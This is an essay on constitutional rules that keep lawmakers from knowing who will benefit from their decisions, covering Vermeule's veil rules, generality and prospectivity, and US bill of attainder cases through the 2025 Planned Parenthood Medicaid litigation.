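# Constitutional rules that keep decision-makers from knowing who will benefit: generality, prospectivity and delayed effect

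## What a veil rule is and how it differs from other checks on self-interest

A veil of ignorance rule, or veil rule, curbs self-interest by making decision-makers uncertain who will gain or lose from their decision. The best-known examples are in constitutions. The United States Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder (legislative acts that punish identified persons without a judicial trial) and ex post facto laws (laws that retroactively create a crime or increase its punishment). Its Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Legislators who want to punish an enemy or raise their own pay therefore can't know exactly whom the law will affect.

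The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule grouped these provisions under one name in 2001. The idea behind the name is older, with one source in political philosophy and another in economics.

### Rawls's veil and Buchanan and Tullock's uncertainty

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He called this situation the original position and said it was purely hypothetical. The people in it do not know their class or social status, their intelligence or strength, or even what they value in life. Someone who does not know whether she is rich or poor cannot choose principles to favor her own class. The aim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, is complete impartiality of judgment.

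Lawyers usually use a thinner veil than his. Legal Theory Lexicon's *The Veil of Ignorance* (2003), a primer for law students, recommends taking people more or less as they are and hiding only which side of a dispute they are on. Suppose a litigant must choose a rule for legal fees, and one option makes a losing defendant pay both sides' fees while a losing plaintiff pays only her own. Plaintiffs will like that rule, but someone who might turn out to be the defendant has a reason to look for a more even one.

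The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock reached a similar conclusion nine years before Rawls's book, without asking anyone to forget anything. Their argument is in the sixth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), online as Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. A person has to choose a voting rule for her group, which sets how many of its N members must agree before the group can act. If the number is low, other people will often make decisions that harm her. That harm falls as the number rises and vanishes at unanimity, because she can then veto anything that hurts her. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort as the number rises, and the increase is steep near unanimity, where every member can hold out for a better deal. She picks the number that minimizes the harm and the effort combined.

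This chooser knows who she is but not how the rule will treat her, because it will govern many decisions over time and she cannot predict which of them she will win. She therefore assumes that she will sometimes be in the majority and sometimes not, and looks for a rule that serves a person in that position. Buchanan and Tullock compare her to a player who discusses the rules of a game before play starts. The label "veil of uncertainty" came later, after Rawls had made the veil of ignorance famous. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), both Rawls and Buchanan think rules have authority because people chose them under fair conditions, but Rawls gets the fairness from a formal veil and Buchanan from uncertainty about the future.

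Buchanan and Tullock list four conditions that must hold before a person would gain from backing a partisan rule. She must foresee the kinds of issues that will arise, and foresee that on some of them the generally efficient rule will produce a result she dislikes. She must have an alternative rule that benefits her on those issues by more than it harms her on all the others. And everybody else must agree to it. Buchanan and Tullock think that people can often meet the first two conditions, so their argument relies on the last two. The agreement condition is especially important because a partisan rule fails without general agreement, even if its backer sees the future clearly.

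Buchanan and Tullock also concede that their argument fails if a society is divided into classes or into racial, religious or ethnic groups solid enough to form lasting coalitions, and one coalition already has the upper hand. Its members know which side they will be on, so they have no selfish reason to grant the others an equal share in government. Buchanan and Tullock think some movement between the groups is enough to rescue the argument, but that movement must already exist, and their theory includes no way to create uncertainty where people have none.

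### Vermeule's step

Both theories are about the choice of basic rules. The usual view is that once a constitution is in force, officials know their interests and pursue them, restrained by voting rules, prohibitions and rivalry between institutions. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, asks whether rules within a constitution can also put working officials under the uncertainty that the theorists had attributed only to its imagined designers.

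Vermeule had a predecessor in Fitts (1990), whose *Can Ignorance Be Bliss?* disagreed with legal scholars who nearly always wanted public decision-makers to have more information. Fitts pointed out that most people would rather not know the date of their own death, and that there are similar cases in politics. Groups that are unsure where they stand in the political system may find it easier to accept redistribution and reach a consensus. Fitts called this "a real-world veil of ignorance". He trusted strong political parties to maintain it, since they channel information to the centre and so leave narrow interests with less of it. Vermeule praises the treatment but focuses on the text of the Constitution and the doctrines that courts have built on it, rather than on parties.

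Vermeule's veil rules make an official uncertain about who will benefit from a decision, because no rule can make her forget who she is. Suppose a decision affects two people, A and B. Rawls's chooser knows how it will affect each of them but not which of them she is. Vermeule's official knows, or can guess, that she is A, but the rule keeps her from knowing whether A or B will benefit more. In both cases, the decision-maker wants to favour herself but can't tell which choice would do so.

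His simplest example is the blind trust. An official who regulates the stock market hands her assets to a trustee, who manages them without telling her what she owns. She may be as greedy as anyone, but she can't skew a decision to benefit her portfolio because she can't tell whether the decision will raise or lower its value. Blind grading and orchestra auditions held behind a screen work the same way. A blind trust is effective only to the extent that the official doesn't know what it holds. If she put a large block of one company's shares into it yesterday, she has a fair idea of what is in it today.

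Vermeule counts favouritism toward relatives and political allies as self-interest because he thinks constitutional rules are too crude to separate the two. He also leaves the exact meaning of impartiality open. Philosophers disagree about whether people behind a veil would maximise average welfare, total welfare or the welfare of the worst off. He argues that constitutional designers don't need to settle this dispute, because the rules target decisions that are wrong by all of those standards, such as punishing political enemies retroactively or voting oneself a salary.

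### A small model

Vermeule's essay contains no mathematics, but a little algebra makes the mechanism exact. Suppose a proposed law brings a benefit G to each member of one group and imposes a loss L on each member of another group of the same size. A self-interested official expects to be in the winning group with probability p. Her expected gain is pG and her expected loss is (1 − p)L, so she supports the law when

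pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as L/G < p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the amount of harm she will tolerate for each unit of good.

| Her chance p of being in the winning group | Harm she tolerates per unit of good |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | just under 0.11 |
| 0.5 | just under 1 |
| 0.75 | just under 3 |
| 0.9 | just under 9 |
| 0.99 | just under 99 |

At p = 0.5 she supports only laws that do more good than harm, as an impartial person would, even though she is purely selfish. At p = 0.9 she accepts almost nine times as much harm as good, so she will vote for a law worth $100 to each winner even if it costs each loser $890. In the top row, an official who expects to lose will block a law unless it does more than nine times as much good as harm. A veil rule pushes p back toward one half, so it should make officials less likely to block beneficial laws as well as less likely to pass harmful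 ones that favor them.

The model makes three assumptions. The first is that the official is risk-neutral, meaning that she values an uncertain payoff at its average. A cautious official at p = 0.5 would reject some laws that do more good than harm. If she followed maximin, the principle Rawls favoured, she would reject every law of this kind, however large G was, because the worst outcome of adopting it is always a loss. The model also assumes that the groups are equal in size. If ten people stand to win and a thousand to lose, p = 0.5 is much too high for an impartial judgment, and p should instead equal the winners' share of the total, about 0.01. Finally, the model assumes that the official cares about nobody else. To the extent that real officials do care about others, they behave better at p = 0.9 than the table predicts, and a veil improves their decisions less.

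### How other checks work

Vermeule thinks conflict-of-interest rules and veil rules work by nearly opposite means, though they look similar and ordinary legal usage counts the blind trust as a conflict-of-interest rule. A veil rule makes the official uncertain whether she will benefit, while a conflict-of-interest rule makes her certain that she won't. In the model, a conflict-of-interest rule removes G and L from her personal payoffs. She then has no selfish reason to vote either way, so her vote depends on whatever other motives she has.

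Some of these rules bar the official from the benefit; Vermeule calls them eligibility rules. His historical example, taken from the political theorist Jon Elster, is the French Constituent Assembly of 1791. Its members were drafting a constitution and could expect to win seats in the legislature it would create, so the worry was that they would give that legislature too much power. On Robespierre's suggestion, they passed a "self-denying ordinance" that made them all ineligible for the first legislature under the new constitution. A drafter who voted for a powerful legislature then knew that he himself would not sit in it.

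Vermeule says the obvious veil rule in Paris would have been a lottery for the seats. Each drafter would have had some chance of a place but no way to know whether he would get one. The ordinance instead removed the drafters' own prospects completely, but a drafter whose friend or ally meant to stand for the legislature still had someone to favour.

Recusal rules replace the decision-maker and leave the benefit in place. A judge with a financial stake in a case must hand it to another judge. When the Senate tries a President on impeachment, the Chief Justice presides in place of the Vice President, who would inherit the office after a conviction. An eligibility rule could have addressed the same danger by letting the Vice President preside but barring him from the succession. That would have given the presidency to what Vermeule calls, at best, the nation's third choice, whereas replacing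 the presiding officer has almost no drawback. Recusal makes sense where a substitute is easy to find, but it is hard to see how it could work for a whole legislature voting on its own pay.

The American framers thought of decisions as the product of motives and opportunities. Veil rules address motive by leaving a selfish official with no better plan than to act impartially, while the separation of powers limits opportunity. James Madison doubted that anyone could cure faction at its source, and in *The Federalist* he dismissed giving all citizens the same interests as "impracticable". He preferred to leave selfish motives in place and divide power among institutions whose members had competing ambitions. If the model has two chambers that must both consent, and one expects to win from a law with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the law passes only if it does more than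 nine times as much good as harm. This arrangement prevents exploitation very well but also blocks many good laws, whereas two chambers that each had a 0.5 probability of winning would pass every law that did more good than harm. Vermeule nevertheless accepts that the separation of powers is the Constitution's main defence against self-interest and that veil rules are an exceptional supplement.

A constitution can also forbid a bad result directly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that impartiality rules out "naked preferences", decisions that favour one group over another based only on political power. Vermeule replies that such a ban is usually not a veil rule, because it does not limit what the decision-maker knows. The legislator may know exactly who will gain, and a court that strikes the law down does so because of what the law does or why the legislature passed it.

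### Five ways to make an official uncertain

Vermeule finds four tactics in constitutional law that can produce the uncertainty. *Prospectivity* requires a law to govern only events that happen after it is made, so legislators cannot yet see who will break it. *Generality* requires a law to address an open class of persons or cases, so legislators run some risk of catching themselves or their friends along with their enemies. *Durability* is the expectation that a decision will stay in force for a long time, whoever holds power later. It makes officials think about future cases in which their interests might be reversed, though Vermeule doubts that it restrains people who care mostly about the near term. *Delay* postpones the effect of a decision until a fixed time has passed or an event such as an election has occurred, so the decision has no effect during the period in which officials can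 best predict their own interests.

The most direct tactic would be randomization. A fair lottery between two equal groups sets p at exactly one half, and political insight can't change it. Vermeule imagines a constitution that draws the starting date of each law by lot, or assigns legislators to electoral districts at random so that they have no particular constituents to please. Ordinary law already uses lotteries to select jury pools and judicial panels, and has used them to award radio spectrum, but constitutional law hardly uses them. The framers probably knew of the option, since they had read the classics and ancient Greek and Roman constitutions chose some officials by lot. Vermeule tentatively favors Elster's suggestion that people who believe in governing by reason are uncomfortable admitting that reason can't settle a question and leaving it to chance, though he notes that he is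 not an intellectual historian.

Vermeule's claims about the rest of the Constitution are limited too. When he calls a clause a veil rule, he is offering the interpretation that he thinks makes best sense of the text and the framers' reasons for it. He is not testing a hypothesis about what caused the clause. The same is true of his explanation of why Congress is subject to more veil rules than the President or the courts, which is based on how much such rules reduce decision-makers' information and willingness to act. Vermeule says he makes no claim about how anyone should design a new constitution. A designer can use his definitions and mechanisms, but will have to make her own case for using veil rules.

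## Generality: when a law is about everyone and when it is about someone

It helps to distinguish four degrees of generality between a law about one person and a law about an open class.

The most specific kind of law names a person. Zoldan (2017), in *The Equal Protection Component of Legislative Generality*, notes that Congress has passed thousands of private immigration acts, each giving a named immigrant, or a few members of one family, a status the ordinary rules would deny them.

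A law can also address a closed class, meaning a group that nobody can enter or leave once the law has passed. In 2005, after a court ordered a hospice to withdraw life support from Terri Schiavo, Congress passed an act that let "any parent" of hers challenge the decision in federal court. The act named neither parent, but only her two parents could use it.

A law that covers an open class with one known member is more general. Suppose a state taxes every airport with more than five runways, and only one airport in the state is that big. Another could grow large enough to be taxed, but every legislator knows who will pay. The most general laws cover open classes whose future members nobody can list, such as everyone who steals after today.

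Lawyers call laws near the specific end special legislation. Zoldan includes laws about individuals and about groups of two to five people, but he treats that cutoff as provisional. He thinks the difficulty of saying how small a group must be probably explains why the modern Supreme Court has been reluctant to enforce any principle against such laws. Even an exact number wouldn't settle whether a law is general, because a legislator can work out where she stands under laws that affect many people or few. "Everyone born before 1970" is a closed class with millions of members, while the airport tax has an open class but falls on one business.

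### The case for general laws

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made generality part of the definition of law. He wrote in the chapter "Law" of *The Social Contract* (1762) that law considers "subjects en masse and actions in the abstract". For him, a law can create privileges or set up a hereditary monarchy, but it can't name the people who receive the privileges or choose the royal family. An order about a particular matter is only a decree, even when the whole people issues it.

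Rousseau's reason is that a law should express the will of the whole people about the whole people. When they decide something about one member, they split into that person and everyone else, and everyone else is no longer the whole people. He went too far when he concluded that a true law can't be unjust because no one is unjust to himself. A rule that binds everyone can hurt some people much more than others, and those people may have opposed it. General wording may also fail to hide who will benefit, as in his monarchy example, where citizens who vote to establish a monarchy may have a good idea who will be king.

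Unlike Rousseau's argument, the economist Friedrich Hayek's depends on the lawgiver's ignorance. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that people who obey general rules are not subject to another person's will, because the lawgiver doesn't know the particular cases to which the rules will apply. He described the ideal law as a command to "unknown people", and thought that laws gradually turn into ordinary commands as they become more specific.

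Hayek accepted that some rules apply only to certain groups, such as the blind or people above a certain age. He judged whether such a distinction is fair by whether majorities both inside and outside the group favour it. If both do, it probably serves both. If only the insiders favour it, it is privilege, and if only the outsiders do, it is discrimination. He admitted that nobody had found an entirely satisfactory criterion, because a drafter can keep adding abstract conditions until only one known person meets them.

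His "chief safeguard" against oppressive rules was that they must bind the people who make and enforce them, with no power to grant exceptions. This safeguard can work without a veil, since a legislator who knows that a speed limit will apply to her has a good reason to set it sensibly.

James Buchanan, the economist who developed the idea of the veil of uncertainty, later extended generality from law to politics as a whole. In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest*, Buchanan and Congleton (1998) argue mainly that general treatment makes government more efficient by preventing majorities from discriminating, though they also appeal to fairness. In an invented example, three taxpayers vote on a program that costs $12, or $4 each. It gives two of them $5 each and the third nothing. The two gain $1 each and vote for it, the third loses $4, and the group as a whole is $2 worse off. If the program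 had to pay everyone equally, each person would receive $3.33 for her $4 and all three would vote against it, so only programs worth more than they cost would pass.

All three voters know exactly what they will get, so the improvement comes from equal treatment rather than from uncertainty. But a majority has little reason to give up its advantage. In *Generality and the political agenda*, a chapter of the book, Buchanan and Congleton call generality "unnatural" in majority politics and link it to constitutional structure.

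Buchanan later proposed an amendment to the United States Constitution against discriminatory taxing and spending, in *Three Amendments* (Cato Unbound, 2005). William Niskanen, chairman of the libertarian Cato Institute, answered in *Reply to Buchanan* (Cato Unbound, 2005) that it wasn't clear how to write such an amendment without causing continual political controversy. The federal judge Alex Kozinski, in *Call Me a Panglossian* (Cato Unbound, 2005), predicted "Bush v. Gore going on 365 days a year". Young (2023), in *Limits of generality for constitutional design*, also finds that Buchanan tended to neglect practical detail. This criticism seems right. The three-taxpayer example is simple because everyone can share cash equally, but a bridge is worth more to the people who live beside it, and a court would have to decide what equal treatment means in that case.

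### Three laws against theft

Vermeule uses three imaginary statutes, each punishing theft with death, to distinguish generality from prospectivity. The first applies to everyone who steals from now on. It is both general and prospective, so neither the attainder ban nor the ex post facto ban covers it.

The second statute applies to everyone who has stolen in the past, when theft was either legal or carried a lighter penalty. Its wording is general, and legislators may have no list of the thieves, but each legislator knows whether she and her friends have ever stolen. If they haven't, the law can only hurt other people. Vermeule calls this statute general, but its class is closed because it looks backward, and nobody can now join or leave the set of people who stole before today.

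The third law applies to "anyone named Vermeule" who steals from now on, in a country that has one Vermeule and no other theft law. He can avoid punishment by not stealing, but everyone else may steal freely, and the legislators know exactly whom they are threatening. Prospectivity only stops legislators from burdening identifiable people for past acts, so generality is needed to stop them from singling those people out for special burdens in the future.

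Vermeule treats the third statute as equivalent to one that names an individual, and thinks it would probably fail any version of the attainder test. But its class is technically open, because someone could marry into the name, so a test that covered only closed classes might miss it. Such a test might also forbid too much. Vermeule cites the Supreme Court's worry about a harmless rule that epileptics need a license to operate dangerous machinery, though that class is open too, since people can develop epilepsy after a law passes. Because of these problems, courts have also asked whether the legislature meant to punish.

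### From general wording to moderate laws

According to the argument that generality works as a veil, lawmakers who must write in general terms can't tell whether a law will cover them or their friends, so they moderate it in case it does. Vermeule claims only that there will be some risk of the law covering them, "however small it may be in practice".

Sometimes a legislator runs very little risk of being harmed by a general law. An honest legislator is sure that she will never steal, so under the first theft statute she has to worry only about a false accusation or a son who steals. A law that jails people for sleeping in public parks and a law that stops a poor family's benefits after one missed appointment are both prospective and highly general, since nobody can list the people they will affect. Yet a legislator with a salary, a house and a pension can be nearly certain that she won't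 be one of those people, much as she could under the retroactive theft law. If she puts her chance of losing from such a law at 1 in 100, and the winners and losers are equally numerous, she will tolerate almost 99 times as much harm as good.

One reply is that lawmakers care about their descendants. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason urged the delegates to attend to the rights of every class, because within a few years their own descendants would be spread through the lowest ranks of society. But in the passage that Vermeule quotes, Mason also said he had often wondered at the indifference of the "superior classes" to this concern. If he was right about their indifference, the prospect of having poor descendants had not influenced many of them.

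Hayek noted that general rules can also fail when lawmakers don't mind being bound by them. A fanatical religious group, for example, might impose restrictions that its own members are happy to observe. He thought such cases were rare, because religion was almost the only ground on which anyone had ever enforced seriously restrictive rules on everybody. He also considered most rules of this kind, such as the Scottish Sabbath, fairly innocuous compared with the restrictions governments impose on selected groups.

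A ban on sleeping in parks is worded to apply to everyone, but in practice it burdens people who have no home. Hayek's test, which asks whether both the people a law burdens and everyone else favour it, handles this case better than looking at the wording alone. If only people with homes favour the ban, it is discrimination by his definition, however general its wording. But a court would have to find out what homeless people think of the law, which is much harder than reading the statute.

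Lawmakers may also feel safe from a harsh general law because they trust the people who enforce it, as when their allies control the prosecutor's office. Vermeule points out that the executive can wait until identified people have broken a general statute and then choose which of them to prosecute. All this suggests that generality restrains lawmakers best when they or their friends might plausibly do what the law regulates, such as driving, inheriting money or criticizing the government.

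### Why burdens get more attention than benefits

The federal bans on bills of attainder and ex post facto laws apply only to burdens. Neither stops Congress from picking out a person and giving her money. Vermeule acknowledges that this might seem to be a problem for his theory, since rewarding a friend is as partial as punishing an enemy.

Vermeule replies that other rules fill part of the gap. People can challenge a targeted benefit under the equal protection guarantee if it has no rational basis, and courts examine it much more strictly if the legislature chose the beneficiaries on forbidden grounds. Some state constitutions also restrict special benefits directly. He adds that targeted burdens plausibly do more harm than targeted benefits. Most people resent having $100 taken from them more than having $100 withheld, though an economist may consider the two equivalent.

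The point about resentment may justify protecting victims of targeted burdens first. It doesn't show that legislators are less tempted to hand out benefits, and a legislator who wants to profit from her office will often be looking for a benefit to hand out. The reply about equal protection depends on courts enforcing it, but Zoldan finds that the Supreme Court has left all but the most egregious special laws alone and has been unwilling even to evaluate them under the Equal Protection Clause.

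His main example is a payment of $174,000 that Congress put into a 2013 spending act for Bonnie Englebardt Lautenberg, the widow of Senator Frank Lautenberg. Congress owed her nothing, and she was already a millionaire, but it routinely made such payments to the surviving spouses of members who had died. A veil wouldn't have helped much here, because married members already didn't know which of them would die in office. That uncertainty gave them a reason to keep the practice going, since they could all expect similar treatment for their own families if they died.

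Zoldan argues that special laws often offend equality, whether equality means treating like cases alike or refusing to reinforce social hierarchy, but he concludes that the Equal Protection Clause can't restrain them by itself. He would have courts read it together with other clauses and doctrines that disfavor laws about particular people, and enforce the principle they share as an independent "value of legislative generality". One of these doctrines comes from *United States v. Klein* (1871), under which Congress can't pass a law that decides who wins a pending lawsuit. Such a law benefits one litigant by burdening the other, so it is hard to place on either side of Vermeule's line. Hayek thought every privilege burdens others in this way, because it is "always discrimination to the rest".

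Zoldan's principle would therefore cover the Lautenberg payment, which the attainder ban can't reach. But because the principle rests on equality, it would also bar a gift to a stranger in whom no legislator had any interest. Zoldan concedes that the Court has recently read *Klein* narrowly, which weakens part of the support for his proposal.

### Germany's ban on single-case laws

Where Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows a statute to restrict a basic right, Article 19(1) expressly requires the statute to apply generally and not merely to a single case. Unlike the American attainder ban, this rule does not depend on punishment. A law that shut down one named newspaper for a harmless-sounding regulatory reason could therefore violate the German rule even if no one regarded the law as a punishment.

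Article 19(1) also applies only to laws that restrict basic rights. A gift to a politician's widow restricts nobody's basic rights, so an opponent would need another ground, such as the guarantee of equality before the law in Article 3. General laws and single-case laws are easy to tell apart at the extremes but harder to distinguish in between. Suppose parliament restricts all newspapers above a certain circulation, and only one is that large. The wording is general, but every member knows which publisher the law will affect, and a judge has to decide which of those facts matters more.

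## The Bill of Attainder Clause in the courts

The American attainder ban, unlike Germany's rule, covers only laws that punish. That limit comes from the English practice that the framers wanted to end.

An English bill of attainder was an act of Parliament that condemned someone for treason or another serious crime. Justia's *Bills of Attainder and Ex Post Facto Laws* opens with an 1833 definition by Supreme Court Justice Joseph Story, who reserved the term for acts that imposed death and called an act with a milder penalty a bill of pains and penalties. In either case, he wrote, the legislature judged guilt without the usual safeguards of a trial and followed the rules of evidence only if it chose to.

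Parliament often turned to attainder because a court couldn't convict. Matthew Steilen's *The Federal Bill of Attainder Clause* (Heritage Foundation) mentions defendants who were in hiding or already dead. In another case, the government accused Sir John Fenwick in 1696 of plotting against William III, but a treason conviction required two witnesses and one had gone abroad. Parliament attainted Fenwick instead, and he was executed. According to *Legislative Disqualifications*, protest against attainder had begun in 1641, and Fenwick's bill passed only with difficulty.

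American legislatures copied the practice. *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* (Zoldan 2016) recounts that in the decade after independence, states passed bills of attainder against political undesirables and confiscated the property of named people. The Convention of 1787 then banned bills of attainder, apparently without debate, in two clauses of Article I, one binding Congress and the other binding the states. *The Bill of Attainder Clauses* (2024) points out that even the Bill of Rights originally restrained only the federal government.

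### What a challenger has to prove

Anyone challenging a law as a bill of attainder must show that it punishes an identifiable person or group without a judicial trial. The group can be large, and the law need not name anyone. Most cases are decided on whether the burden the law imposes is a punishment. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, set out three tests for punishment in *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025), following a 1977 Supreme Court decision.

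The historical test compares the burden with those that legislatures once imposed on people they condemned, such as death, prison, banishment and punitive confiscation. The list also includes bans on working in particular jobs, which were added because of American experience. Under the functional test, a court considers whether the law can reasonably be said to serve a purpose other than punishment, given the type and severity of the burden. Under the motivational test, the court searches the legislative record for an intent to punish.

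Challengers rarely win. The First Circuit lists only five Supreme Court decisions that struck down a law as a bill of attainder, and three of them concerned measures against former Confederates.

### From loyalty oaths to a class of one

Missouri's constitution of 1865 required clergy, teachers and members of other professions to swear that they had never supported the Confederacy. A court fined John Cummings, a Catholic priest, $500 for preaching without taking the oath. Congress demanded a similar oath from lawyers in the federal courts. Augustus Garland had a pardon from President Andrew Johnson, but he couldn't honestly take the oath because he had sat in the Confederate Congress. In 1867, the Supreme Court struck down both requirements in *Cummings v. Missouri* and *Ex parte Garland*. *Bill of Attainder* explains that the oaths deprived former rebels of their livelihoods without a trial.

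Both oaths were general in form, since every priest or lawyer had to take one. But the disqualifying conduct was already in the past, so a Missouri delegate who had always backed the Union knew that the oath could never exclude him. Despite the general wording, the Court treated the oaths as directed at a closed class of people.

The law at issue in *United States v. Lovett* (1946) named its targets openly. Martin Dies, who chaired the House committee on un-American activities, had denounced a group of federal employees as "crackpot, radical bureaucrats" with ties to Communist organizations. At a closed hearing, the House let them testify but refused them lawyers and access to the FBI reports against them. Congress then put a provision in a 1943 spending act that cut off the salaries of three of them, Robert Lovett, Goodwin Watson and William Dodd. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the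 act because he needed the money for the war, but he said the provision was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed. *Lovett* established that Congress can't use its power over the budget to punish named people, even through a provision that convicts nobody of a crime and on its face only controls spending.

The law in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Brown* (1965) was less specific. It made serving on a union's executive board a crime for anyone who was a Communist Party member or had been one in the previous five years. Archie Brown was a San Francisco longshoreman and open Communist whose union local had elected him to its board three times. A court sentenced him to six months in prison, although, according to the Federalist Society, no evidence at his trial suggested that he had broken any other law or was planning a political strike.

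The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress could exclude from union office anyone whose acts or characteristics made political strikes likely, but had to leave the courts to decide who fit that description and couldn't itself decide that Communists did. The dissenters saw party membership as a convenient shorthand for those same characteristics. Warren also had to explain why the Court had once upheld a law that kept people who worked for securities underwriters from becoming directors of national banks. He said that law was a conflict-of-interest rule dealing with a temptation to which anyone in both positions might yield, and that Congress could adopt it without condemning any particular group.

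*Brown* is hard to reconcile with a definition of specificity based on closed classes. The law professor Roderick Hills argues in *Is Amendment 2 Really a Bill of Attainder?* that a law "names" people only if it defines a closed class, whose whole membership legislators could in theory know. The Court held that the law in *Brown* was a bill of attainder even though its class was open. Anyone could join the Communist Party after the law passed, and a member who resigned could hold union office five years later.

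The closed-class test is also too broad if it condemns every law that burdens such a class. As Vermeule notes, the Supreme Court made this point in a footnote to *Brown*, using the example of a rule that epileptics need a license to operate dangerous machinery. A truly closed class is a better example. Suppose a drug that left the market years ago damaged the balance of everyone who took it, and a new law requires those people to pass a medical test before they operate cranes. Nobody can enter or leave this class, and legislators could probably get a list of its members, but the law is still an ordinary safety measure. Courts therefore need to know why the legislature chose the class as well as who is in it.

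Richard Nixon's case further reduced the importance of specificity. After he resigned in 1974, he agreed with the head of the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal property, to store about 42 million pages of documents and 880 tapes near his California home. Neither could open them without the other's consent. Congress responded with an act that ordered the agency to take custody of the material, return what was private and arrange public access to the rest. The act named Nixon and applied to no other president.

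The Supreme Court upheld the act in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). The majority called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because the papers of other recent presidents were already in libraries and only his needed urgent attention. Justice William Brennan wrote that the attainder ban does not confine Congress to "legislating for the universe, or legislating only benefits, or not legislating at all". The majority also found no punishment under any of the three tests, since Congress had good reasons to preserve evidence for criminal trials and records of historical value.

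Burger dissented in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, calling the ruling "a grave repudiation of nearly 200 years of judicial precedent". Vermeule thinks the decision dubious. His doubt is easy to understand, because every member of Congress who voted for the act knew whom it would burden and that it would never reach the member's own papers. Nixon was a formerly powerful politician, and Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority, observed that attainders had usually targeted such politicians, according to the Federalist Society's *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*.

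### Laws that name companies

Since 1977, Congress has often been able to burden a named target by giving a reason other than punishment. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 named twenty local telephone companies that had once belonged to AT&T. It barred them from offering long-distance service in their own regions until they opened their local networks to competitors, and it restricted their electronic publishing. Federal appeals courts upheld these rules in *SBC Communications v. FCC* and two *BellSouth v. FCC* cases, all in 1998. The judges accepted that a company with a local monopoly could use it to hurt rivals in other markets. GTE, another large local carrier, was not on the list, but the courts thought its more scattered territory could justify treating it differently.

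In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using any product of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and Congress feared that the Russian government would exploit that access. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ban as a security measure. Kaspersky complained that other companies posed similar risks, but the court replied that the Bill of Attainder Clause "does not require narrow tailoring", meaning that Congress may deal with one source of danger and leave similar ones alone.

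The 2024 law on TikTok went further, because it set up a general procedure but exempted its main target from it. For most apps controlled by a foreign adversary, the restrictions applied only if the president determined that the app was a significant threat. Congress made that decision itself for TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, which had to sell the app's American business or have it cut off from app stores. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024). It distinguished a forced sale from confiscation and called the sale "a rather conventional response to a security risk", as the Heritage Foundation essay reports. Dozens of statements by individual legislators did not persuade the judges that Congress as a whole meant to punish. The Supreme Court affirmed in January 2025, but it considered only the free-speech challenge.

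A law is also more likely to survive if the people it burdens can escape the burden. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied federal student aid to men who had failed to register for the draft, partly because they could register late and qualify again. In 2010 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld a funding ban that named the community organizing group ACORN, reasoning that withholding appropriations from a corporation isn't a traditional punishment. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Lovett* unless the difference between a corporation's grant and a person's salary matters a great deal.

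Companies sometimes win bill of attainder challenges. New York barred the utility Consolidated Edison from charging its customers for the costs of an outage at its Indian Point nuclear plant. The Second Circuit held in 2002 that the law was a bill of attainder, because there was evidence that legislators wanted to punish the company and no wholly nonpunitive purpose justified the law.

An individual won in *Foretich v. United States* (2003). Elizabeth Morgan had accused her former husband, Eric Foretich, of sexually abusing their daughter. He denied it, and no court found that he had abused her. Morgan hid the girl and spent more than two years in jail for disobeying a court order that gave Foretich visits. In 1996 Congress passed an act that named nobody but whose conditions fit only this family. It prevented the local courts in Washington from granting Foretich visits without his daughter's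 consent. The D.C. Circuit struck down the act. The government said Congress wanted to protect the child, but a law with that aim would have covered other children in the same position. The act also in effect branded Foretich an abuser.

The same court decided *Foretich* and *Kaspersky*, and the laws were about equally specific. The difference seems to be whether each law made sense if its target had done nothing wrong. An innocent Kaspersky could still be a security risk if the Russian government could force it to cooperate. The act against Foretich was hard to explain unless Congress believed he was guilty.

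### Planned Parenthood's challenge in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent recent attainder claim concerned a provision of the tax and spending act that President Donald Trump signed on July 4, 2025. For one year, the provision withheld federal money under Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, from any provider that met four conditions. The provider had to be a nonprofit, work mainly in family planning as an "essential community provider", offer abortions outside narrow exceptions, and have received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in fiscal year 2023. Thirty-seven of Planned Parenthood's 47 member organizations and two unrelated providers met all four. Other federal law already stopped Medicaid from paying for most abortions.

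Judge Indira Talwani blocked the provision in July 2025, writing that Planned Parenthood was "likely to establish that Congress singled them out with punitive intent" (quoted in TRT World, *US judge blocks Trump administration's bid to defund Planned Parenthood*). She compared the loss of funds to an employment ban, since clinics would have to give up either abortions or their Medicaid patients. The government said the aim was to stop Medicaid funding for abortion providers, but she found that the provision served this aim poorly because it did not affect most other abortion providers. She also cited legislators who had said they wanted to defund Planned Parenthood.

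The First Circuit reversed her on December 12, 2025. The judges accepted that the burden was severe, that the fit was imperfect and that several members of Congress had wanted to defund the organization. But they gave Congress wide discretion over spending, and they stressed that the clinics could keep the money if they stopped performing abortions. They reasoned that punishment responds to past conduct, while a call to defund an organization usually aims to change its future conduct. Because they found no punishment, they did not decide whether the law was specific enough to be an attainder.

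This distinction between past and future is hard to reconcile with *Brown*, in which the Supreme Court said that a law can be a bill of attainder even if its aim is to discourage future conduct. The First Circuit treated *Brown* as a case about past associations. That is partly right, since a Communist who resigned still had to wait five years. But the Medicaid provision also depended on the past, because the 2023 payments had already been made and a provider that grew later couldn't enter the class on its own. The provision also depended on whether a provider offered abortions as of October 1, 2025, which left less than three months to stop. Legislators could have listed nearly all the organizations they were about to burden.

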